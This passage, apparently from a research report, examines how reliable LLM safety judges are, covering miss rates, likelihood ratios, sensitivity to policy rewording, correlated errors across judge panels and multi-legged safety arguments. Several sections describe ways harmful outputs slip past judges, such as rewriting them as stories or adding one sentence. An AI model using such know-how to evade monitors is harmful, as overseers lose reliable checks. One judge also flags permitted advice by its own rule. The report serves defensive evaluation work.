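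General-purpose models are less predictable as judges. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) summarizes an earlier test of such judges on 596 human-labelled outputs, reported in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026). According to that summary, the judges' flags were usually right, but the share of harmful outputs they caught was erratic.

Bin Safi gives an extreme example from November, in which eight judges sorted 900 outputs into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them but never chose "compliance", which the reference judge chose 128 times. Refusals made up 72% of the reference verdicts, so a judge could agree often without recognising any harmful output. If everything except compliance counts as a pass, Llama passed all 900 outputs, so its passes provided no evidence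 of safety. Counting how often a judge uses each verdict would have revealed the problem without human labels.

The reference judge also seems to have missed much of the compliance. Volunteers labelled samples from this set and from a second set of 900. Weighted to represent the full sets, their labels put compliance at 28.2% and 27.1%, while the reference judge found 14.9% and 16.5% on the same samples. Even if the judge raised no false alarms, it missed 47% and 39% of what the volunteers called compliance. These figures are rough because the samples had only 89 and 99 rated outputs.

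The miss rates lead to very different likelihood ratios:

| Audit | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, Mistral Medium 3 | 0 of 1,658 | at least 57 |
| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, JADES | about 8% and 9% | about 12 and 10 |
| *AI Security Leaderboard*, cyberattacks | 11.4% | at most 9 |
| *AI Security Leaderboard*, biology | 33% | at most 3 |
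| Bin Safi, reference judge | at least 39% and 47% | at most 2.6 and 2.1 |
| Afrasyab, GPT-5.4-nano | 0 of 6 | at least 1.4 |

The limits in the first and last rows use the highest miss rate that the data allow, while the other rows use the measured rates. The sets differ in difficulty and in what counts as harmful, so the table does not rank the judges. It shows that the ratio of 9.5 invented for the health judge is realistic for a good judge, but a developer cannot assume that a given judge reaches it. The SARSteer labels discussed earlier supported a ratio of at least 19, but for the narrower task of telling refusals from compliance.

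### Agreement, ranking and confidence

Many studies validate a judge with a single measure of agreement. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses to harmful requests in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. One person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge and the person had very good agreement on whether a response gave useful help with the harmful request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. The judge worked almost as well on Chinese (0.82) and mixed text (0.81) as on English (0.92).

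A kappa of 0.86 does not determine the miss rate, because kappa treats misses and false alarms alike. If 30% of the 185 responses were unsafe, the same kappa would be consistent with any miss rate from zero to about 19%. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately added unsafe responses to the sample, and if they used the judge's verdicts to find them, the sample contains too few misses. Publishing the four counts behind the kappa, with the sampling weights, would resolve both issues.

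Other benchmarks test whether a judge ranks outputs correctly. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 12 responses to each harmful request in *HarmMetric Eval*. Four were harmful, three were safe, three were irrelevant and two were useless, such as a response that promises instructions but gives none. A judge gets full marks for a request if it scores every harmful response above all the others.

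With each of four judging prompts, GPT-4o scored all the harmful responses above a plain refusal for at least 94% of the requests. It did worse on empty promises, often rating them as very harmful even when the prompt told it not to. Its best overall score was 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for a simple measure of shared words. However, that measure needs a harmful reference answer, which a live filter does not have.

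The trained classifiers had a more serious problem for anyone relying on passes. HarmBench's classifier scored all four harmful responses above a plain refusal for only 58% of the requests. Because it answers yes or no, it must have passed at least one harmful response or flagged the refusal for the other 42%. Llama Guard gave an average score of 0.08, where 1 is unsafe, to harmful instructions presented as educational examples of what not to do. Yang and colleagues do not report miss rates at a fixed threshold, but an average that low suggests Llama Guard would pass most responses of this kind.

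Some judges return a level of confidence as well as a verdict. A developer could use these figures directly if 90% confidence meant that the judge was right nine times out of ten. Sarkar (2026) tested this in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, using invented advertisements for cryptocurrency products that a judge assessed under two principles of UK financial regulation. The average gap between the judge's confidence and how often the advertisements complied was 0.22 to 0.27. After Sarkar fitted a simple correction to 20 examples, the gap on the remaining ones was 0.04 to 0.10.

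So a few labels can make a judge's confidence much more meaningful. But Sarkar assigned all the labels without outside annotators, and the judge was the same model that had written the advertisements. The correction also depends on the base rate. About half of the advertisements complied, so a corrected 10% chance of "unsafe" corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety. For the health assistant, where 1% of answers are unsafe, the same ratio would give about a 0.1% chance that an answer is unsafe. A developer who used the 10% figure for the health assistant would overstate that chance about 90 times.

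Agreement also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge GPT-4o-mini's responses in two areas. One covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other covered violence, crime and similar topics. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance. On whether the English responses were safe, alpha was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. GPT-4o-mini gave all of its own responses the same verdict.

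The study had no human labels, so it could measure how consistent the judges were but not how often they missed problems. However, when one judge flags most of the advice and others pass nearly all of it, they cannot all be right. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments and found it better at detecting appropriate content than at detecting omissions, such as a missing warning. Health advice, like financial advice, can be dangerous because of what it leaves out, as when an answer plays down an emergency without saying anything false.

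### What to score a judge against when experts disagree

All the miss rates above are accurate only if the labels are right. For rare harms, even a few wrong labels can badly distort the estimate. Suppose physicians label all 10,000 of the health assistant's answers and mistakenly call one safe answer in 200 unsafe. That adds about 50 wrong "unsafe" labels to the 100 right ones. The judge correctly passes about 47 of those 50 safe answers, but these passes count as misses, so its measured miss rate rises from 10% to 38%.

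Rechecking the apparent misses would remove most of these errors, but it would not reveal unsafe answers that both the judge and the physicians had overlooked. The physicians should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they and the judge agreed. They should do so without seeing the judge's decisions because, as in the Replika study, a labeller who can see the models' judgments may become more likely to agree with them.

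A judge that disagrees with a human label is not always wrong. *GuidedBench* (2025) had two experts independently label 700 outputs, chosen at random from 32,491, and the experts agreed on 93.4% of them. One judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the first expert on 97.1% and with the second on 94.9%. If every label was a plain yes or no, these figures imply that the judge differed from both experts on only 5 outputs, while the first expert differed from the other two on 15 and the second on 31. The judge agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. This does not show that it is more accurate than both, since it may share some of the first expert's mistakes. But with only one expert's labels, we could not tell whether a judge this good was making errors or just disagreeing with that expert. For the health assistant, the experts' disagreement rate of 6.6% would be more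 than six times the base rate.

Experts can also disagree because they define harm differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts unworkable instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, while Yang and colleagues count a response as harmful only if it would effectively help. A judge that passes useless instructions is therefore wrong only under the first definition, so a miss rate has little meaning without the labelling guide. Not every dispute affects the result, though. Bin Safi had to decide how to classify replies that explained how to protect card data when the request was how to steal it. The decision moved the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points but hardly affected the share of harmful replies, because these replies were harmless either way.

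A developer can take a majority vote, as Afrasyab did, or count an answer as unsafe if any expert objects. The stricter rule makes sense for severe harms because it keeps one expert's valid objection from being outvoted, but it also lets one careless rater distort the result. If the experts disagree about a fact, such as the maximum dose for a child, they can look it up and correct the label. If they disagree about what good care is, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, there may be no correct label. The developer then has to decide which view to adopt in its policy and validate the judge against that.

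In either case, it helps to report the miss rate separately for answers that every expert called unsafe and answers that only some did. Suppose the physicians all agreed that 80 of the health assistant's 100 unsafe answers were unsafe and disagreed about the other 20. If the judge missed 2 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, its miss rates would be 2.5% and 40%. The overall miss rate of 10% would not show that 8 of the 10 misses were answers that some physicians would also have passed.

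## Experiments that test what a judge's verdict depends on

A developer can find some of a judge's faults without human labels by changing the judge's input and checking whether the verdict changes. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict on answer A. Lowering the child's weight in the question until the recommended dose is twice the maximum should change the verdict from a pass to a flag.

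Suppose an irrelevant change alters the verdict on a share *d* of the outputs. On each of those outputs, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If both verdicts are wrong on a further share *b*, the error rates before and after the change add up to d + 2b, so at least one of them is d/2 + b or more. The test does not measure *b*, so it shows only that one of the error rates is at least d/2. A judge that passes everything never changes its verdict, so its *d* is zero and all its errors are in *b*. Changes that should alter the verdict would expose that judge, but they might not expose one that responds to every change of dose and uses the wrong maximum dose for one drug.

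### Rewording the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied both kinds of test to judges of AI agents. They set three requirements:

- Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts.
- Making a policy stricter or more lenient should change verdicts in the matching direction and in proportion.
- Any remaining instability should be concentrated on cases about which informed people disagree.

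The researchers drew 500 records of agents at work from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and three other small models judged 200 to 300 each. The policy gave six grounds for calling a record unsafe, such as helping with fraud or sharing user data without authorisation. Another model then rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of each obligation, the exceptions and the default verdict when in doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. The annotators accepted 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest.

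To allow for variation between runs, Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the share of pairs of runs that disagreed:

excess flips = (verdicts changed by the rewrite) − (verdicts changed by rerunning).

Without the correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge. It changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but its verdicts also differed between identical runs 6.8% of the time. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, which replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

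| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Excess flips: sentence structure | Excess flips: synonyms | Excess flips: exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
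| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 9.1% as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, although Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4%. Weng and colleagues added GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, to see whether scale helps. It changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than after a rerun. Its main weakness was that its verdicts varied between runs. 6.3% of identical pairs disagreed, so a single pass from this judge can depend on which run the developer happened to keep.

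For example, DeepSeek's verdict flipped on a record in which an agent had republished public-health content from a website. Human labellers considered this safe, and DeepSeek passed the record in all three runs with the original policy. It returned "unsafe" both after the synonym rewrite and after the exceptions were moved, on the grounds that the agent had not checked the copyright.

Some of the rewrites may change the policy's meaning. The paper's own example of synonyms replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", and a lawyer might not treat these as equivalent. Putting an exception first may also give it more emphasis, though Weng and colleagues reply that a judge should apply the whole policy whatever its order. Either way, developers have a practical problem, because two people who believe they have written the same policy can get different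 verdicts.

Such differences can exceed the rate of a rare harm. If a harmless edit to the policy raised the health judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, a developer who still corrected with the old rate would estimate that 4.5% of answers are unsafe instead of 1%.

### Making the policy stricter or more lenient

The strict policy called any sharing of user data unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. The lenient policy called sharing unsafe only when there was significant harm or clear evidence that the user had not authorised it. Across the five judges, 516 verdicts changed when the lenient policy replaced the strict one. All but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were clearly taking the policy into account.

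Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to meaningful changes and to mere rewording "with comparable strength". Their figures do not support this for large changes, since switching from strict to lenient changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite did. The conclusion fits small changes better, because softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flips of between −2.5% and 6.1%, about the same as rewording.

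A judge could also have changed its verdicts in the right direction without applying the rest of the policy, because the strict policy included an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt and the lenient one an instruction to lean towards "safe". To meet the second requirement, verdicts must also change in proportion to the shift in the policy. Weng and colleagues report how many verdicts changed, but not how many should have. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree. The four small judges still changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear records. If the labellers' standards resembled the two policies, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong each time a judge changed its verdict on a clear record.

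Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, including general and specialised models, and found that the judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their built-in assumptions. A judge may therefore apply a stricter or looser policy on familiar harms but fail to apply an unusual rule. A developer whose policy contains such a rule, for example one specific to a country, should test the judge with pairs of answers that differ only in whether they break the rule.

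### Clear cases and the composite score

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite. Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' flips were unreasonable, but these percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of records and rewrites in the sample. Three of the five kinds of rewrite counted as equivalent. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench records were clear, so flips spread evenly over records and rewrites would have given 30%, compared with the observed 18%. For Claude and DeepSeek, two-thirds of the records were clear, so an even spread would have given 40%, compared with the observed 31% for Claude and 43% for DeepSeek.

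Comparing clear and disputed records directly is more informative. For these three judges, equivalent rewrites caused excess flips of 2.7% to 3.7% on clear records and 3.3% to 4.0% on disputed ones. Verdicts were almost as unstable on records where people agreed as on those where they disagreed, which is good evidence that the judges fail the third requirement.

Weng and colleagues combine the three requirements into a Policy Invariance Score:

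score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U]).

*E* is the rate of excess flips after equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. *R* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the right direction, and *U* is the share of all flips that are unreasonable. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, GPT-5.6-sol 0.54, Claude 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on whether replies the software could not read count as flips.

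The score is a poor guide to how much a judge can be trusted. *U* accounts for 87% to 90% of the points that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and DeepSeek lost, and for all of those that GPT-5.6-sol lost, even though GPT-5.6-sol's flips may just be variation between runs. Because *U* is the share of flips that were unreasonable, a judge that changed only one verdict in the whole test would score zero if that change was unreasonable. The multiplier of 5, which Weng and colleagues chose so that the worst result would be near zero, also exaggerates the differences between judges. Without it, scores would range from 0.81 to 0.94 instead of from 0.03 to 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own priorities. GPT-5.4-mini still came first in nearly every trial with random weights, but those trials don't remove the effect of its different mix of records.

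The separate figures are more useful, and Weng and colleagues propose publishing them in a "Judge Card". The card records the judge's version, the date, the policy, the settings, the variation between runs, the results for each requirement and the number of unreadable replies. Each card applies to only one policy. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest rate of excess flips among the small judges (1.1%) to the highest (6.1%), while Claude's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Cards also go out of date. When the researchers later repeated the original test, DeepSeek's score had risen from 0.28 to 0.48 and Gemini's rate of excess flips after changes in sentence structure had fallen from 10.4% to 2.1%, possibly because the providers had updated the models.

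### Changing the style of the output

The policy can also stay fixed while the output changes in ways that do not affect its safety. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them unsafe by a majority of three human labels, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels on at least 99%. Bullet points made little difference to four specialised judges, but stories made a large one:

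| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | Likelihood ratio of a pass, original | Likelihood ratio of a pass, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 44 | 7.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 22 | 41 |

With only 50 unsafe responses, each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, so the ratios are rough. WildGuard went from one miss to six. Its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because it also raised fewer false alarms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the extra misses. Eiras and colleagues also found that outputs designed to deceive a judge can fool some judges completely, so none of these error rates apply where someone has a reason to deceive the judge.

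A judge can agree well with the human labels in a validation set even if it relies on style. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) points out that this will happen with a judge that only detects apologies if most of the safe responses in the set contain one. The paper tested 11 judges that compare two responses and choose the safer one. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time and GPT-4o strongly preferred it, while Command R tended to choose the other one. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and neither were those that agreed better with people.

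That test exaggerates the problem, because the apology was the only difference the judge could act on. When the responses came from two different models, adding apologies to one side shifted that side's share of wins by at most 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the responses shifted it by up to 29. A judge that reads one output at a time avoids the order effect but can still be swayed by apologies.

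Some newer judges do much better. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including a simple keyword filter, on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals with fixed sentences added before or after them. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.4% of its correct verdicts on the harmful replies, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at most 0.3%. But one added sentence turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into passes, and another did the same to 12.3% of those from Llama Guard 4, which companies use as a live filter.

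The added sentence raised GPT-4o-mini's misses from 9 to 65 of the 300 harmful replies, so the likelihood ratio of its pass fell from at most 33 to at most 4.6. Llama Guard 4's misses rose from 23 to 56, and its ratio fell from at most 13 to at most 5.4. Rerunning the judges did not help much. Llama Guard 4 repeated nearly all its new errors in each of three runs, so agreement between runs was no sign that the verdict was right.

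Changing GPT-4o-mini's grading prompt helped far more. A shorter prompt that told it to ignore tone and grade only harmful content reduced the 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already told it to judge content and not tone, so a developer cannot assume that such an instruction works without testing it.

The sentences with the largest effects also added a claim about the reply, so they changed more than style. Sentences that changed only the tone altered about 2% of the two weak judges' correct verdicts. The replies also came from old models, and many broke off mid-sentence. In the two worst cases, neither judge made a new error on replies about malware, and the errors were concentrated in topics where the harmful content is ordinary prose. This is still worrying for the health assistant, because health answers are ordinary prose and most of them contain caveats and reassurance.

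### Withholding the evidence

The most direct way to learn whether a verdict depends on a piece of information is to remove that information. Researchers have done this mainly with judges that check factual claims. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Qwen 3.5 a set of passages for each of 300 claims. The judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". In one condition, the researchers replaced all the relevant passages with passages written for other claims. The smaller judge (9 billion parameters) still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one (27 billion) decided 21.

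Most of these verdicts matched the reference label (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21), perhaps because the judges had learnt the facts in training or because some of the substitute passages happened to be relevant. Scoring the verdicts against labels would therefore have hidden much of the problem. A safety judge that passes an answer about paracetamol because it has learnt that such answers are usually safe will also be right most of the time, but its pass is little evidence that the dose in answer A is safe.

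A judge that declines more often can reach fewer correct verdicts overall. With the relevant passages restored, the larger judge answered "not enough information" for 151 claims and the smaller one for 93. The larger judge was right slightly more often when it decided (81% against 75%), but it was right on only 156 claims, against 186 for the smaller one. In one case, a passage reported the prison sentences of two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque, and the larger judge declined to confirm the claim because the passage did not name them.

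### Evidence on both sides

A judge can also have all the evidence and ignore one side of it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges returned "supported" or "refuted" on 21% to 48% of the claims, even though the prompt described when to answer "conflicting", forbade picking a side in such cases and gave three worked examples. With a prompt that only named the options, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

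Xu then asked each judge to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the claims with conflicting evidence, and on 18 of these it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33, and had listed evidence for the other side on 23. So even when a judge's written rationale mentions a danger, the danger may not have affected the verdict. Listing the evidence reduced the errors for three of the four judges, but partly because they now called some one-sided evidence conflicting.

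One of Xu's examples, which is close to health advice, is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. Many readers would accept that verdict, and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the error rates are uncertain. But an answer can likewise be safe for most people and dangerous for a few, and the danger to those few may be reason enough for a safety judge to fail it.

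### Why a judge needs a "cannot tell" option

The rates do not apply to safety verdicts, because checking a claim against passages is a different task. But missing information also affects safety judges, and it is probably a worse problem for them. A fact-checking judge needs evidence to call a claim supported, whereas a safety judge can pass an answer because it found nothing wrong. For example, if the conversation omits the child's weight, the text may contain nothing that looks dangerous.

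A judge that can return only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot report that it is unable to assess an answer. In Xu's experiments, judges without a "conflicting" option picked a side on at least 84% of the conflicting claims, while a panel that had the option did so on 19%. A safety policy could instead require the judge to flag every answer it cannot assess, but people could not then distinguish dangerous answers from those that only lack a fact.

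A "cannot tell" option strengthens a pass only if the judge uses it on a larger share of the unsafe answers it would otherwise pass than of the safe ones. In the running example, the health judge passes 10 of the 100 unsafe answers and 9,405 of the 9,900 safe ones. Suppose it now answers "cannot tell" on 6 of those 10 and 940 of those 9,405. The miss rate falls from 10% to 4%, the share of safe answers that pass falls from 95% to 85.5%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 9.5 to about 21. People then have 946 more answers to review. If the judge instead withheld one pass in ten whether or not the answer was safe, the ratio would stay at 9.5 despite the extra review.

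To find out which of these happens, the developer can take conversations in which the answer's safety depends on one fact, such as the child's weight or a second medicine containing paracetamol, and delete that fact. The judge should answer "cannot tell" on the shortened conversations and still give a verdict on the complete ones. If it passes both versions equally often, its pass does not depend on the fact.

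## What a second judge or another kind of check adds

To catch unsafe answers that the health judge misses, a developer can have a second judge read every answer and release only those that both judges pass. Suppose the second judge, like the first, misses 10% of unsafe answers and flags 5% of safe ones. Its pass on answer A adds evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have flagged a dangerous dose that the first judge missed.

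### How surprising the second pass is

The likelihood ratio of two passes is the ratio for the first pass multiplied by a ratio for the second:

[(1 − f) / m] × [P(second passes | safe, first passed) / P(second passes | unsafe, first passed)].

The last term is the share of the first judge's misses that the second judge also misses. If the judges err independently, this share is 10%, and the joint ratio is 9.5 × 9.5, or about 90. If the second judge misses 60% of what the first misses, its pass multiplies the first judge's ratio by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and the joint ratio is about 15. The table assumes throughout that false alarms are independent.

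| Share of the first judge's misses that the second also misses | Unsafe answers that pass both, out of 100 | Joint likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 90 |
| 32.5% | 3.25 | 28 |
| 60% | 6 | 15 |
| 100% | 10 | 9.0 |

In the last row, the joint ratio is below a single judge's 9.5. The second judge passes every unsafe answer the first judge missed, but wrongly flags some safe answers the first judge passed. Among answers that passed the first judge, the second is therefore slightly more likely to pass an unsafe one than a safe one.

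Two judges can miss the same unsafe answers because some are harder to recognise than others. In an earlier example, the health judge missed 2.5% of the 80 answers that every physician called unsafe and 40% of the 20 that only some did. A second judge with the same two rates, and otherwise independent errors, would miss about a third of the answers the first missed, as in the second row.

If we don't know how the two judges' verdicts depend on each other, the Fréchet bounds give the possible range for how often both pass an answer. For two events with probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Both judges could therefore pass anywhere from 0% to 10% of unsafe answers and from 90% to 95% of safe ones. The joint ratio is at least 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 and has no upper limit, so we can't tell from the judges' separate error rates whether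 the second one adds anything.

The developer can avoid the problem by treating the pair as one judge and measuring how often both miss the same labelled answer. By the rule of three, showing a joint ratio of 90 requires about 300 unsafe examples with no joint miss. Smaller sets give less precise estimates. If both judges miss the same 6 of 100 unsafe examples, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 40.

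### Judges that are wrong together

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared how often its four safety judges agreed with each other and how often they were right. For several of the harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. The average of the judges' scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three had got wrong. Three of the four judges were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs, but on only 17% to 30% of these. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same on both sets.

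A shared tendency to flag outputs would also produce this drop, so it does not prove that the judges share blind spots. Suppose each judge flags 80% of outputs at random without reading them. On a set that is half harmful and half harmless, each judge is right half the time. The outputs that three such judges all get wrong are almost all harmless, and a fourth judge would be right on only about 21% of them. Developers should therefore measure dependence between judges separately for harmful and harmless outputs. The audit also left out any harmful outputs that every judge would pass, because a fifth judge had filtered the outputs. Those omitted outputs matter most when two judges both pass an output.

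### How many votes a panel is worth

Several researchers have summarised dependence as an effective number of votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges soon stops helping.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The label for each question was the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent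 judges.

The usual remedies did not help. Rewording the prompt hardly changed how many votes the panel was worth, asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. The two most strongly correlated judges came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. People often disagreed about these questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

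A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

More accurate judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. On a general benchmark the three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the misses of two judges like the health judge had a correlation of 0.56, the second would miss 60% of what the first misses.

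On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences for training safer models, the correlation between the three judges was 0.60, and together they were worth 1.37 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. This is the most relevant evidence for safety judges, but choosing between two responses is a different task from deciding whether one response is safe.

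Wrong labels could also explain part of the correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the case right appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong, two judges with independent errors, each with a measured error rate of 8%, would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed their estimate for a panel of ten weaker judges (five small open models with two prompts each). But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the cases, so a few wrong labels changed the estimate much less than they would for judges that are rarely wrong.

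Combining strong and weak judges reduces the correlation between their errors. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes on the safety pairs from 1.96 to 3.11 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On the general benchmark, however, the majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate (93%) than that of the mixture (92%). Low correlation is not enough, since a judge that flips a coin makes errors independent of the other judges' errors, but its pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so provides no evidence of safety.

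The effective number of votes can rise while the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated judges failing together by reversing labels on pairs where judges prone to favouring one position had strongly supported the worse response. The correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority was wrong more often. For a safety case, the share of the first judge's misses that the second catches is a better figure to report.

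The second judge should also differ from the model it judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models' answers are, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. They then had nine judges mark other models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

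Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but Hossain and colleagues' results with newer ones are consistent with this. If the health assistant and both judges have learnt the same wrong fact about a drug, the assistant will repeat it and both judges will pass the answer.

### Arguments with two legs

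Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared errors by using different kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, trace this idea to design diversity, in which engineers build different versions of a component so that one mistake does not make them all fail. In a safety case, each kind of evidence forms a "leg" of the argument.

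Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the confidence in a claim supported by two legs, testing and an analysis of the code. If the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of the doubts each leaves, so legs that give 95% and 90% confidence leave 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Two independent legs that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together. Without independence, the Fréchet bounds again limit what the developer can claim, because the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

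Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this 99.5% by the confidence that the legs are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone gave. This seems too pessimistic, because the tests would still justify 95% confidence even if the legs overlapped completely. Using 95% for that case gives about 99% overall.

Multiplying the doubts left by an LLM judge's passes can also greatly understate the risk. One pass leaves a 0.11% chance that an ordinary health answer is unsafe. For two independent passes, multiplying the doubts gives about 0.0001%, but Bayes' rule gives 0.011%, a hundred times as much. Each 0.11% already accounts for 99% of answers being safe, so the product counts that twice. Multiplying the likelihood ratios and applying the base rate once avoids this error.

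### When a second success lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the system meets its specification. The tests can mislead if the oracle that judges them is faulty and overlooks failures, and the verification can mislead if the specification is wrong. The model assumes the worst in both cases, so a faulty oracle never reports a failure, and every system passes verification if the specification is wrong.

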